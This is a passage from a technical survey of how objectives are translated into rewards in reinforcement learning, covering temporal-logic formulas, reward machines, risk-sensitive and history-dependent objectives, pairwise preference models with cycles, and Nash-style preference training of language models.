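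When some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with two chains of states. One chain had marked transitions throughout but ended in failure, while the other had none until it reached a successful end. When ζ was low, Q-learning assigned both chains the same value, and choosing between them at random gave a 50% chance of success. Q-learning distinguished the chains and succeeded every time only when ζ was close enough to 1. *Mungojerrie* (2021), a software tool for learning from such formulas, includes several of these schemes, one of which can produce suboptimal policies.

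Rewards in the sink arrive late, so learning needs long episodes. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) give the rewards earlier, in a version equivalent to discounted reward with a biased discount. Alur and colleagues describe another scheme, which uses two discount factors. States that count towards acceptance give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discount what follows by γ₁. All other states give no reward and discount what follows by γ₂, which is closer to 1.

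Alur and colleagues show how to merge several discount factors into one by adding an extra chance that the run ends when it reaches certain states. So with the automaton's memory and a discount factor close enough to 1, discounted reward can produce an optimal policy for any temporal-logic formula in a known environment. How close the factor must be to 1 still depends on the transition probabilities.

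### Long-run average reward

Long-run average reward doesn't require choosing a discount factor. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 per step forever afterwards. The average is then 1 on successful runs and 0 on all others, so every policy's expected average equals its chance of success. The expected average is 1 for the safe route, however long it takes, and 0.4 for the risky route. If the machine instead gives 1 per step until the robot enters the fire and 0 afterwards, the expected average equals the chance of satisfying "always not fire". Alur and colleagues use these two machines to prove that both wishes have valid translations into average reward.

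Some wishes require the machines' memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. Under any Markov reward, a car that visits once and then stays on the road forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because both averages equal the reward for staying. Even a designer who knows everything about the environment therefore can't choose a Markov reward that gives the car that does what the owner wants a higher average than the one that never visits.

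"Infinitely often" is harder to translate. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels, such as "light is green", translates "infinitely often green" into average reward for every environment. Such a machine has finitely many states, and greens can be so far apart that a run with infinitely many greens earns barely more than a run with none. A policy that usually gets frequent greens but sometimes gets none then has a higher average reward than one that is certain to get infinitely many greens, but rarely. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a machine that also sees the environment's states could do better.

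*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that long-run average reward can stand in for every ω-regular objective. The construction runs the objective's automaton alongside the environment and finds sets of states where the robot can stay forever and satisfy the objective by taking one prescribed action in each state. A reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot is in such a set and follows the prescription, and it stops giving reward if the robot deviates. The robot still has to learn how to reach one of these sets.

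The sets that qualify depend on which transitions are possible, and the designer may not know which are. The machine therefore records every transition that has occurred and recomputes the sets from this record. If the robot has deviated, it becomes eligible for reward again when it discovers a new transition.

Under this reward, no policy's long-run average reward exceeds its chance of satisfying the formula, and the best average equals the best chance. A policy within ε of the best average is therefore within ε of the best chance. The machine can be large, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of transitions. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can use a machine about as small as the automaton.

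### Blackwell optimality

Most learning algorithms with strong guarantees are for discounted reward, so it helps to know when a discounted problem has the same solution as an average-reward one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. In a finite environment with a Markov reward, a stationary Blackwell optimal policy always exists, and it also maximises the long-run average reward.

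In the two-room house from the start, shuttling coffee is Blackwell optimal, but at discount factors below 2/3, delivering one cup and then waiting in the study has a higher return. This threshold depends on the rewards as well as the environment. If the reward for waiting is w per step instead of 0.4, the threshold is w/(1 − w) for any w between 0 and 0.5. Raising w to 0.49 moves the threshold to 0.96, and raising it to 0.499 moves it to 0.996. The closer the two long-run averages are, the closer to 1 the discount factor must be for shuttling to have the higher return.

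Blackwell optimality is stricter than having the best average reward. A robot that idles in the kitchen for a thousand steps and then shuttles forever also earns the best possible average, 0.5, but at every discount factor it earns a lower return than a robot that shuttles from the start.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses Blackwell optimality to learn without knowing the threshold. In round k, its algorithm solves the discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, to within 1/k of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the solver fails only finitely often, and from some round on every policy it returns is optimal for average reward. Together with the translation, this gave the first proof that a learner can, in the limit, find optimal policies for temporal-logic formulas.

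Nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that round. With the safe and risky routes, the discount factor passes the threshold in round 109. If the safe route took 10,000 steps, that wouldn't happen until about round 10,900, and the robot would keep taking the risky route until then.

### What finite experience cannot settle

This uncertainty is not specific to one algorithm. A learning method has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee if, after a number of steps fixed in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal-logic formula is learnable in this sense, in polynomially many steps, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula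 is true. "Safe for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but none of the three wishes at the start of the section does.

The proof starts from two environments, each of which gives a robot two levers. Each pull of one lever takes the robot to the goal with probability p, each pull of the other drops it into a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which lever is which, so the robot cannot tell them apart until a pull has an effect. A robot that always pulls the right lever is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always pulls the wrong lever is certain to end up in the trap. If p is one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens in the first 1,000 pulls, in which case the robot can still only guess which lever is right.

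To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) pulls. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 pulls when p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Discounted reward does allow such guarantees, because it makes the difficult cases unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the right lever is worth only 0.0001, so a robot that guesses wrong loses almost nothing, whereas it would lose everything under "eventually goal". An engineer who replaces the formula with a discounted reward therefore gets a guarantee about a different wish.

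Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that has a guarantee for the formula itself if someone supplies the smallest transition probability. The same information is enough to choose a discount factor for "eventually goal". Suppose the environment has ten states and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1. As long as success is still possible, the best policy then reaches the goal within ten steps with a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰. T is therefore at most 10¹¹, so a discount factor within 10⁻¹³ of 1 keeps the loss below 0.01. A discount factor that close to 1 is of little use in practice, because a learning algorithm would have to plan trillions of steps ahead. A direct estimate of how long success takes, such as the lift's 1% chance of arriving at each step, is far more useful.

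### Deadlines instead of discounts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 evaluate runs of limited length instead of endless ones. When a run has a last step, a designer can give a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true and use no discounting, so the expected return equals the chance of success. The remaining difficulties are writing the formula, tracking progress and finding the rare runs that receive any reward.

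In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) make formulas easier to write. Their logic allows conditions such as "within this distance of the shelf, carrying item H123, and weighing less than 10". Ordinary temporal logic would need separate code to turn each condition into a true-or-false label. They translate a tractable part of the logic into automata for training. To cope with rare rewards, they also let the robot learn from failed runs as if it had been pursuing another goal.

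A formula can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a robot that has to pass through a middle region, part of which is a trap, on its way to a goal. The paper's system uses the robot's failed attempts to find the trap, then removes it from the region. Every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so a policy's success rate on the original is at least as high as on the refined formula. But the refinement can exclude some runs that the owner would have accepted.

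The automaton can also grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) replace it with a neural network that predicts, from the run so far, whether the robot will satisfy the specification. The policy uses the network's internal features as its memory. If the predictor is accurate enough, and different stages of progress lead to clearly different chances of success, an optimal policy needs no other memory. The method did better than automaton-based ones on navigation tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. It also handled a task that no finite automaton can check, in which one event must occur some number of times and then another must occur the same number of times.

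A deadline can distort a wish as badly as a discount factor does. With a limit of 50 steps, the safe route scores 0 and the risky route 0.4, so the robot takes the risky route and gives up 0.6 of its chance of eventually reaching the goal, as it did with a discount factor of 0.99. With a limit of 100 steps, it takes the safe route. But an owner who knows the building can judge much more easily whether 50 steps is enough to reach the goal than whether 0.99 is close enough to 1.

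## History and risk replaced by step-by-step reward

Wishes such as "coffee first, then the mail" or "at least three deliveries by evening" depend on what has already happened. A Markov reward can express them only if the state records the relevant part of the past, so how practical such a reward is depends on how much the state has to record.

### Coffee first, then mail

The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues provide this memory through two rules. The first determines the next machine state based on the current one and the events that just occurred, such as "coffee" or "office". The second gives each machine state its own Markov reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state. A machine with only one state is therefore an ordinary Markov reward function.

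"Deliver coffee to the office, then deliver the mail" takes four states and a final one:

| Machine state | Event that changes it | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot reaches the office | Needs mail | 0 |
| Needs mail | Robot reaches the mail room | Carrying mail | 0 |
| Carrying mail | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |

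On a grid with 100 cells, the robot now has 400 combinations of position and machine state to learn about. The machine does not count a visit to the mail room made before the robot delivers the coffee, so an owner who would let the robot collect the coffee and mail on one trip needs a different machine.

Reward machines can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. Like other finite automata, they can't count arbitrarily high.

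*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this limit with a language that stores variables. The language can require a robot to go some distance north and then the same distance south, but the corresponding machine may have infinitely many states. An earlier system based on this language hid the monitor's state from the agent, so the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could see. Agents that could see the monitor's state learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

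Even a complete record of what happened is not enough to tell whether a preference about what could have happened was met. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known house, a Markov reward can penalise every state from which the robot can't get back. But these states differ from house to house, so no single reward expresses the preference in all of them.

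### How much history is enough

Suppose the reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far, but always lies between 0 and 1. With discount factor γ, all the rewards from step H onwards add at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

to the return. A designer can therefore pay the true reward for the first H steps and nothing afterwards. This reward only has to distinguish histories of fewer than H steps, and there are finitely many of those, so a large enough reward machine can track them all.

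The shortened reward undervalues each policy by at most γ^H / (1 − γ) and never overvalues one, so optimising it loses at most that amount, rather than the usual twice the error. This bound doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same machine works for all of them. Such a bound could not be guaranteed when using discounted reward for infinite-horizon objectives, but here the objective itself gives little weight to the distant future.

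With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. To keep the loss below 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum, H must be at least 44. Even if the robot has only one state and two actions, there are then about 17.6 trillion histories to distinguish. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the loss below 1% of the maximum raises H to 459 steps, and the number of histories has 139 digits.

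This construction is a worst case, and many wishes need far less memory. The coffee-and-mail machine needs only four states because most details of the robot's route don't matter.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Suppose a robot serves Alice and Bob, who each value a cup of coffee at 1. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and the robot adds their returns. A cup at step t then has a weight of 0.9^t + 0.5^t, so the weights are 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and so on. No single discount factor can produce these weights, because it would make each weight the same fraction of the one before. Here the fraction starts at 0.70, rises to 0.76 and 0.81, and approaches 0.90 as Bob's share fades.

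A short clock almost solves the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cup at step t should earn 1 + (5/9)^t. If the clock stops at step 7 and every cup from then on earns 1, the reward leaves out only what Bob gets from that step on, which is at most 0.5^7 + 0.5^8 + … = 1/64. Eight clock states keep the loss below 0.016, out of a possible return of 12.

Different discount factors do more harm when the objectives compete. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses at each step between work, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working is worth 3.20, playing twice and then working 3.18, and playing forever 1.00.

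The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it adds up the two objectives again tomorrow, it faces the same choice and plays again, so it plays forever and loses 2.20. A Markov reward that makes the agent always work does better but still loses 0.20, because no stationary policy is worth more than 3.00.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If objectives may have different discount factors, no rule for combining them can guarantee that three conditions hold together. First, the objectives and their combination all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Second, every objective has some influence on the combination. Third, the combination is indifferent between two plans whenever all the objectives are.

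The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the combination to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, delaying both by one step multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, so the combination must have a discount factor of 0.9. But by the same argument, two plans that are equally good for work but not for play require a discount factor of 0.5.

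Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step, so that the weights depend on history. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This method adds only one number per objective to the state.

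The drawback of consistency is that the first moment's preferences settle everything that follows. After ten steps, Bob's weight is about 0.3% of Alice's, even if he wants coffee as much as ever. Pitis therefore suggests "historical discounting", which blends the shrunken weights with fresh ones at every step. In a test where the agent gradually came to value only occasional play, a blend with 90% of the old weights produced a plan worth 3.105 by the first day's standards. The best plan by those standards was worth 3.200 but never allowed the agent to play again.

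### Three cups by the end of the day

Attitudes to risk create a similar need for memory. Suppose an owner is expecting three guests, so each missing cup costs 1 and extra cups are worthless. The robot makes two trips. The first brings either no cups or two, with equal probability. On the second, the robot can take a safe route that always brings one cup, or a risky route that brings three cups with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. The expected number of missing cups is:

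| Cups after the first trip | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot should take the risky route only if it has no cups yet, which leaves 0.9 cups missing on average. If its state doesn't include the number of cups, it has to take the same route however many it has. Always taking the safe route leaves 1 cup missing on average, and always taking the risky route leaves 1.2. A reward of 1 per cup leads the robot to always take the risky route, the worst of these options, because that route brings more cups on average.

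Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm, or any other standard risk-averse utility, of another reward's return. An exception is a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way and so already records the past.

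Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs their condition on the discount factor. The theorem does need some lower limit, because it fails at a discount factor of 0.1. Suppose one reward gives 0, 1 and 2 for three actions, and another gives 0, 1 and 3 for the same three actions. At 0.1, an earlier difference in reward outweighs all later differences combined, so both rewards rank all runs in the same order, even though neither return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

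If the state includes the running total, the designer can make each step's reward equal to the change in utility. Bowling and colleagues used the same construction with the whole history in place of the running total. For the three guests, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each of the first three cups and nothing after that. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so maximising their expected sum minimises the expected number of missing cups.

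The same idea works with discounting. Suppose the owner wants a discounted return of at least 5 and cares only about any shortfall, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The memory stores the remaining gap. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the gap and divides the result by 0.9, which keeps the gap on the same scale as future rewards. The robot receives each reward in full until the gap closes.

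A finite memory is enough here too. Future rewards can't close a gap above 10, so all such gaps can share one memory value. If smaller gaps are rounded to the nearest 1/90, each rounding error is at most 1/180, and the errors discounted back to the start add up to at most 0.05. The stand-in's value for each policy is therefore off by at most 0.05, and optimising it loses at most 0.1. This takes about 900 memory values, while the general construction needed trillions of histories for the same guarantee.

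### Planning without the running total

Recording the total makes planning more expensive, so it helps to know when it is unnecessary. Dynamic programming works without the total only if the best action in each state never depends on it. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which objectives qualify when there is a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Up to equivalent ways of writing them, the only continuous ones are the expected return and the exponential utility

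(1/λ) ln E[exp(λG)],

where G is the total return and E denotes the average over chance. A negative λ means aversion to risk and a positive λ means a taste for it.

Adding c to every possible return multiplies exp(λG) by the same factor, so the utility rises by c and no preference changes. In the example with three guests, the safe route on the second trip has a utility of 1, while the risky route has 0.48 at λ = −1 and 1.09 at λ = −0.1. Unlike the owner who needs exactly three cups, a very cautious owner therefore always prefers the safe route and a mildly cautious one always prefers the risky route, however many cups have already arrived.

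With discounting, even the exponential utility loses this property. Dynamic programming can still optimize it if risk aversion changes from step to step, but the resulting policy is not stationary.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average. Marthe and colleagues prove that, without the running total, this doesn't add any objectives to the list. It does make it possible to estimate other objectives for a fixed policy. If the method stores N quantiles of the distribution, the error is at most

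L × H² × R / (2N),

where H is the number of steps, R is the range of the reward at one step, and L measures how sensitive the objective is to changes in returns.

One such objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For CVaR, L is 1/α. Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a 70-step chain where each step paid 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 quantiles. For the worst tenth of outcomes, the bound on the error is 24.5, on returns between 0 and 70. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 would take 49,000 quantiles. The actual errors were smaller than the bound, but they also grew with the square of the number of steps. Even perfect estimates for every policy wouldn't enable dynamic programming to find the best one.

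### Planning with the running total

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine return distributions with a running total, which they call "stock". They guarantee good results if the objective meets three conditions:

- If one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it stays at least as good when the starting point is random.
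- Multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a preference.
- For endless discounted runs, the objective is at most L times as sensitive as the returns themselves.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial guess that every return is 0, their bound on the loss after n rounds of planning is 20L × 0.9^n. For the expected shortfall below a target, L is 1, so 51 rounds bring the loss below 0.1. The bound assumes exact calculations, but a practical system has to approximate both the distributions and the running total.

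| Objective | Exact planning without the total | Planning with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Runs of limited length, no discounting | Runs of limited length, no discounting |
| Expected shortfall below a target | No | Yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | No | Runs of limited length |
| Probability of beating a target | No | Runs of limited length |
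| CVaR | No | Yes, with a search over targets |

The third condition rules out a kind of procrastination. Suppose a robot can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, and its owner only wants the return to be above 0. Collecting the reward tomorrow is as good as collecting it today, so the robot can choose to wait in every round of planning and never collect anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues don't know whether the third condition is necessary, but this example shows that some kind of continuity is.

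CVaR needs a search because the right target depends on the policy. The planner minimises the expected shortfall for many targets, then picks the target that gives the best CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this can get within any chosen distance of the best possible CVaR. But the planning has to be very accurate when α is small. Suppose one plan always returns 1, and another returns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Their expected shortfalls below 1 differ by only 0.01, but the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 1 for the first plan and 0.9 for the second.

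Starting the total at minus the target also lets one agent pursue many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong just by changing its starting total. They argue that stating the objective directly can save designers from inventing special rewards. To show how badly such rewards can fail, they cite a 2023 review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of these, a driver would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

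### Which histories can share a memory state

A clock, a set of weights and a running total all replace a long history with something shorter. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general rule for finding the smallest such replacement when the number of steps is fixed. The theory starts from preferences over pairs, each consisting of a past and a plan for the future. Its main axioms are:

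- **Weak order:** preferences are complete and transitive, even between pairs with different pasts.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the past or the plan don't cause preferences to jump.
- **Dynamic consistency:** if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is at least as good now.
- **Terminal compatibility:** in the last period, preferences agree with a given score for the complete history.

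With some technical conditions, these axioms let us calculate the value of a plan one step at a time, though the calculation may depend on the whole past. Haskell then merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them under every future plan, and both conditions still hold after any identical next step. The merged histories serve as a memory of the past, and no smaller memory supports the same step-by-step calculation. If the available choices also depend only on this memory, and some continuity conditions hold, a policy that uses it can be as good as one that uses the full history.

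For the owner with three guests, this rule merges all histories with three or more cups, because later steps can't change how many cups are missing. It keeps totals of 0, 1 and 2 separate, so four memory values are enough.

The first axiom is demanding. In one of Haskell's examples, a person compares the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. Nobody can choose their past, so no actual choice could reveal this preference.

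The smallest exact memory can also be very large, because the rule merges two histories only if the owner is exactly indifferent between them. If the owner minds falling short of a discounted return of 5, gaps of 3 and 3.001 must stay separate. The rounded memory, with about 900 values, merges them and adds at most 0.1 to the expected shortfall.

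## Pairwise comparisons replaced by a single score

In the cases so far, someone wrote the objective down. When people only compare answers in pairs, the most complete record of their preferences is a table giving, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the probability that they prefer one to the other. For ten answers, the table has 45 independent entries. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score and computes all 45 probabilities from the differences between scores, only nine of which are independent.

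### What a score forces

In the Bradley–Terry model, if one item beats another with probability p, the gap between their scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 0.85 at 70%. These gaps add up, so if A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, A must beat C with log-odds of 1.69, or 84.5% of the time. The model cannot fit a table with any other figure for A against C.

Giving each answer a single score rules out cycles and fixes how strong each preference must be, given the others. Replacing the logistic function with another curve loosens the constraint on strength but doesn't remove it. Whatever the curve, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This is called strong stochastic transitivity.

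### A 70% cycle

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair and is off by 20 percentage points each time. Its average training loss is 0.693 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) per comparison, about 0.08 more than the 0.611 for the true probabilities.

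To measure the loss, let a policy's value be its win rate against its strongest rival. Always giving answer A has a value of only 30%, because C beats it 70% of the time, and always giving B or C has the same value. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% against each of them, which is the highest possible value because any policy ties with a copy of itself. Always giving the same answer therefore has a regret of 0.2. If each answer always beat the next, the regret would be 0.5, the largest possible.

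Equal scores don't push training toward the even mixture. Under the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, they leave the language model where it started. If it started by giving A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, it still does so after training and wins only 36% of comparisons against C. In real data, chance makes one score slightly higher than the others. If the penalty's weight β is small, training then puts nearly all the probability on that answer. The same problem arose with the plants and the worst-off objective, where the best policy was also a mixture.

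### Splitting a table into scores and a remainder

Jiang and colleagues introduced a way to measure how far a table is from any set of scores, now called HodgeRank, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). With equal data on every pair, it can be applied to log-odds as follows:

1. Convert each probability to log-odds.
2. Give each answer a score equal to its average log-odds against all the answers, counting 0 against itself.
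3. Subtract the gap between the two scores from each pair's log-odds. The remainder is what no scores can explain.

These scores minimise the total squared error in log-odds. Bradley–Terry training weights errors differently, so its scores can differ somewhat. In the 70% cycle, all three scores are 0, so the error on every pair is the full 0.85.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Remainder on each pair | Top-scoring answer | Its lowest win rate |
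|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | A | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 0.20 | A | 70% |
| 60% | 99% | 60% | 1.53 | B | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | A | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | All tie | 30% |

The third row has no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. But B almost always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so B gets the highest score. A system trained on the scores gives B, although people prefer A to B 60% of the time. Changing the curve would not help, because any scores that fit the results against C have to put B above A.

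If the remainder is at most ε on every pair, the top-scoring answer beats every rival with a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(ε)), because its log-odds of winning can't be lower than −ε. For the 70% cycle, this bound is exactly 30%. For the third row, it is 18%, well below the actual 40%, so a large remainder shows that the loss may be large but doesn't measure it. The extra training loss is at most an eighth of the average squared remainder. For the cycle, that limit is 0.090 nats, close to the true 0.082.

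With more answers, HodgeRank splits the remainder again, into cycles among three answers and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. The second kind arises when some pairs have no data. For example, if people compare four answers only in a ring, and each beats the next 70% of the time, no three answers have all been compared with each other, but no set of scores fits the results. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) instead measures the misfit in probabilities, as the distance between the observed table and one that fits a Bradley–Terry model.

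### Vectors instead of scores

A general preference model gives each answer a vector instead of a single score, but keeps most of the convenience of scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced it for language models. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea goes back to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility that allows cyclic preferences.

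In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that A beats B are the sine of the angle from B to A. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Each answer is favored over those less than half a turn behind it and tends to lose to the rest. With three answers spaced 120 degrees apart, the log-odds are 0.866 in one direction for each pair, so the answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 70.4% of the time. Larger versions add the sines from several circles, with weights that depend on the prompt. Training fits the vectors to people's choices just as it fits scores.

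A model that takes two answers together as input can also represent cycles, but it needs a separate pass for every pair, which means 4,950 passes to compare 100 answers. A general preference model computes one vector for each of the 100 answers and then compares the vectors arithmetically.

A single circle can't represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. If three answers in a cycle are evenly spaced on the circle, the sines of a fourth answer's angles to them add up to zero, so it can't beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding circles makes such an answer possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of circles there is a cycle that no answer can beat entirely. They therefore add an ordinary score gap to the vector term, much as HodgeRank separates scores from the remainder. On constructed data with one dominant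 answer and a cycle among three others, this hybrid learned faster and became more accurate than a two-circle model. A single-circle model never learned the cycle.

On ordinary data the gains are small. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on the same 80,000-pair dataset and tested how often it picked the best of four answers:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
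| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The figures are for the better of two vector sizes. The hybrid's lead on the larger model is about as big as the changes caused by small design decisions. For example, removing the rule that vectors have length 1 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point in one version of the hybrid and raised it by 0.6 in another. The test also rewards finding a best answer, so it provides little evidence about cycles, which have no best answer. The hybrid also did not separate the two parts cleanly. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but they did not, which suggests that the "cyclic" part also carried some of the ranking.

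### Training against a rival

A preference model that can represent cycles doesn't determine which answer to give. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce an answer and the preferred answer wins. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes this as a matrix game, in which one policy's win rate over another is the average of the matrix's entries, weighted by how often the two policies give each answer.

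The procedure starts by fitting a model of the table to the comparisons, as in the protocol that Zeng and colleagues describe. One common way to find the equilibrium is then self-play:

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Estimate each answer's win rate against the policy's other answers.
3. Multiply each answer's probability by exp(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
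4. Repeat, and average the policies from all rounds.

Against the model that gives A 80% of the time in the 70% cycle, C wins 64% of comparisons, A 50% and B 36%, so the first round makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B starts to gain, and then A. The policy keeps cycling, but its average over rounds approaches the even mixture. Huang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Munos and colleagues' version adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the policies themselves converge.

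The equilibrium can give the answers unequal probabilities. In the fourth row of the table above, where A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each, the equilibrium chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. The scores favour A, even though it usually loses to C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the equilibrium must mix answers when no answer beats every other answer more than half the time.

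It is less clear whether an owner should want this mixture. It protects a developer whose model will be compared with rivals on a leaderboard. But a user gets only one answer, and in the fourth row one user in six gets B, which loses to A 90% of the time. Mixing makes more sense if the table's probabilities combine different people's preferences than if they describe one person's.

### Gains and costs

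In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a practical method of this family. In each of three rounds, the model being trained writes five answers per prompt. GPT-4o, the teacher, adds a sixth and rates all six from 0 to 6. Pairs whose ratings differ enough become training data. In experiments run in 2024, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

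One run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors. The average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. GPT-4o wrote the example answers, wrote the answers the models competed against, and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to write like it. Without the example answers, Llama's adjusted win rate was about 7 points lower.

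These gains are not evidence that cycles matter, because a rating from 0 to 6 is a single score and pairs built from one set of ratings can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences. They also evaluated a single final model, while the theoretical guarantee applies to the average over rounds.

Huang and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the effect. They trained Gemma-2-9B by self-play. Its adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 38.4% to 48.8% when a Bradley–Terry model supplied the preferences, and to 52.2% at best when the hybrid model did. About three quarters of the improvement therefore needed no cyclic part. The remaining 3.4 points cannot be attributed entirely to the richer format, because the hybrid runs also used a new training schedule that begins with the scores alone and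 phases in the cyclic part.

Later variants change the method for finding the equilibrium or the number of policies in the game. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy against several opponents at once and reports better results than earlier methods on instruction following and reasoning.

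### How often judgements really cycle

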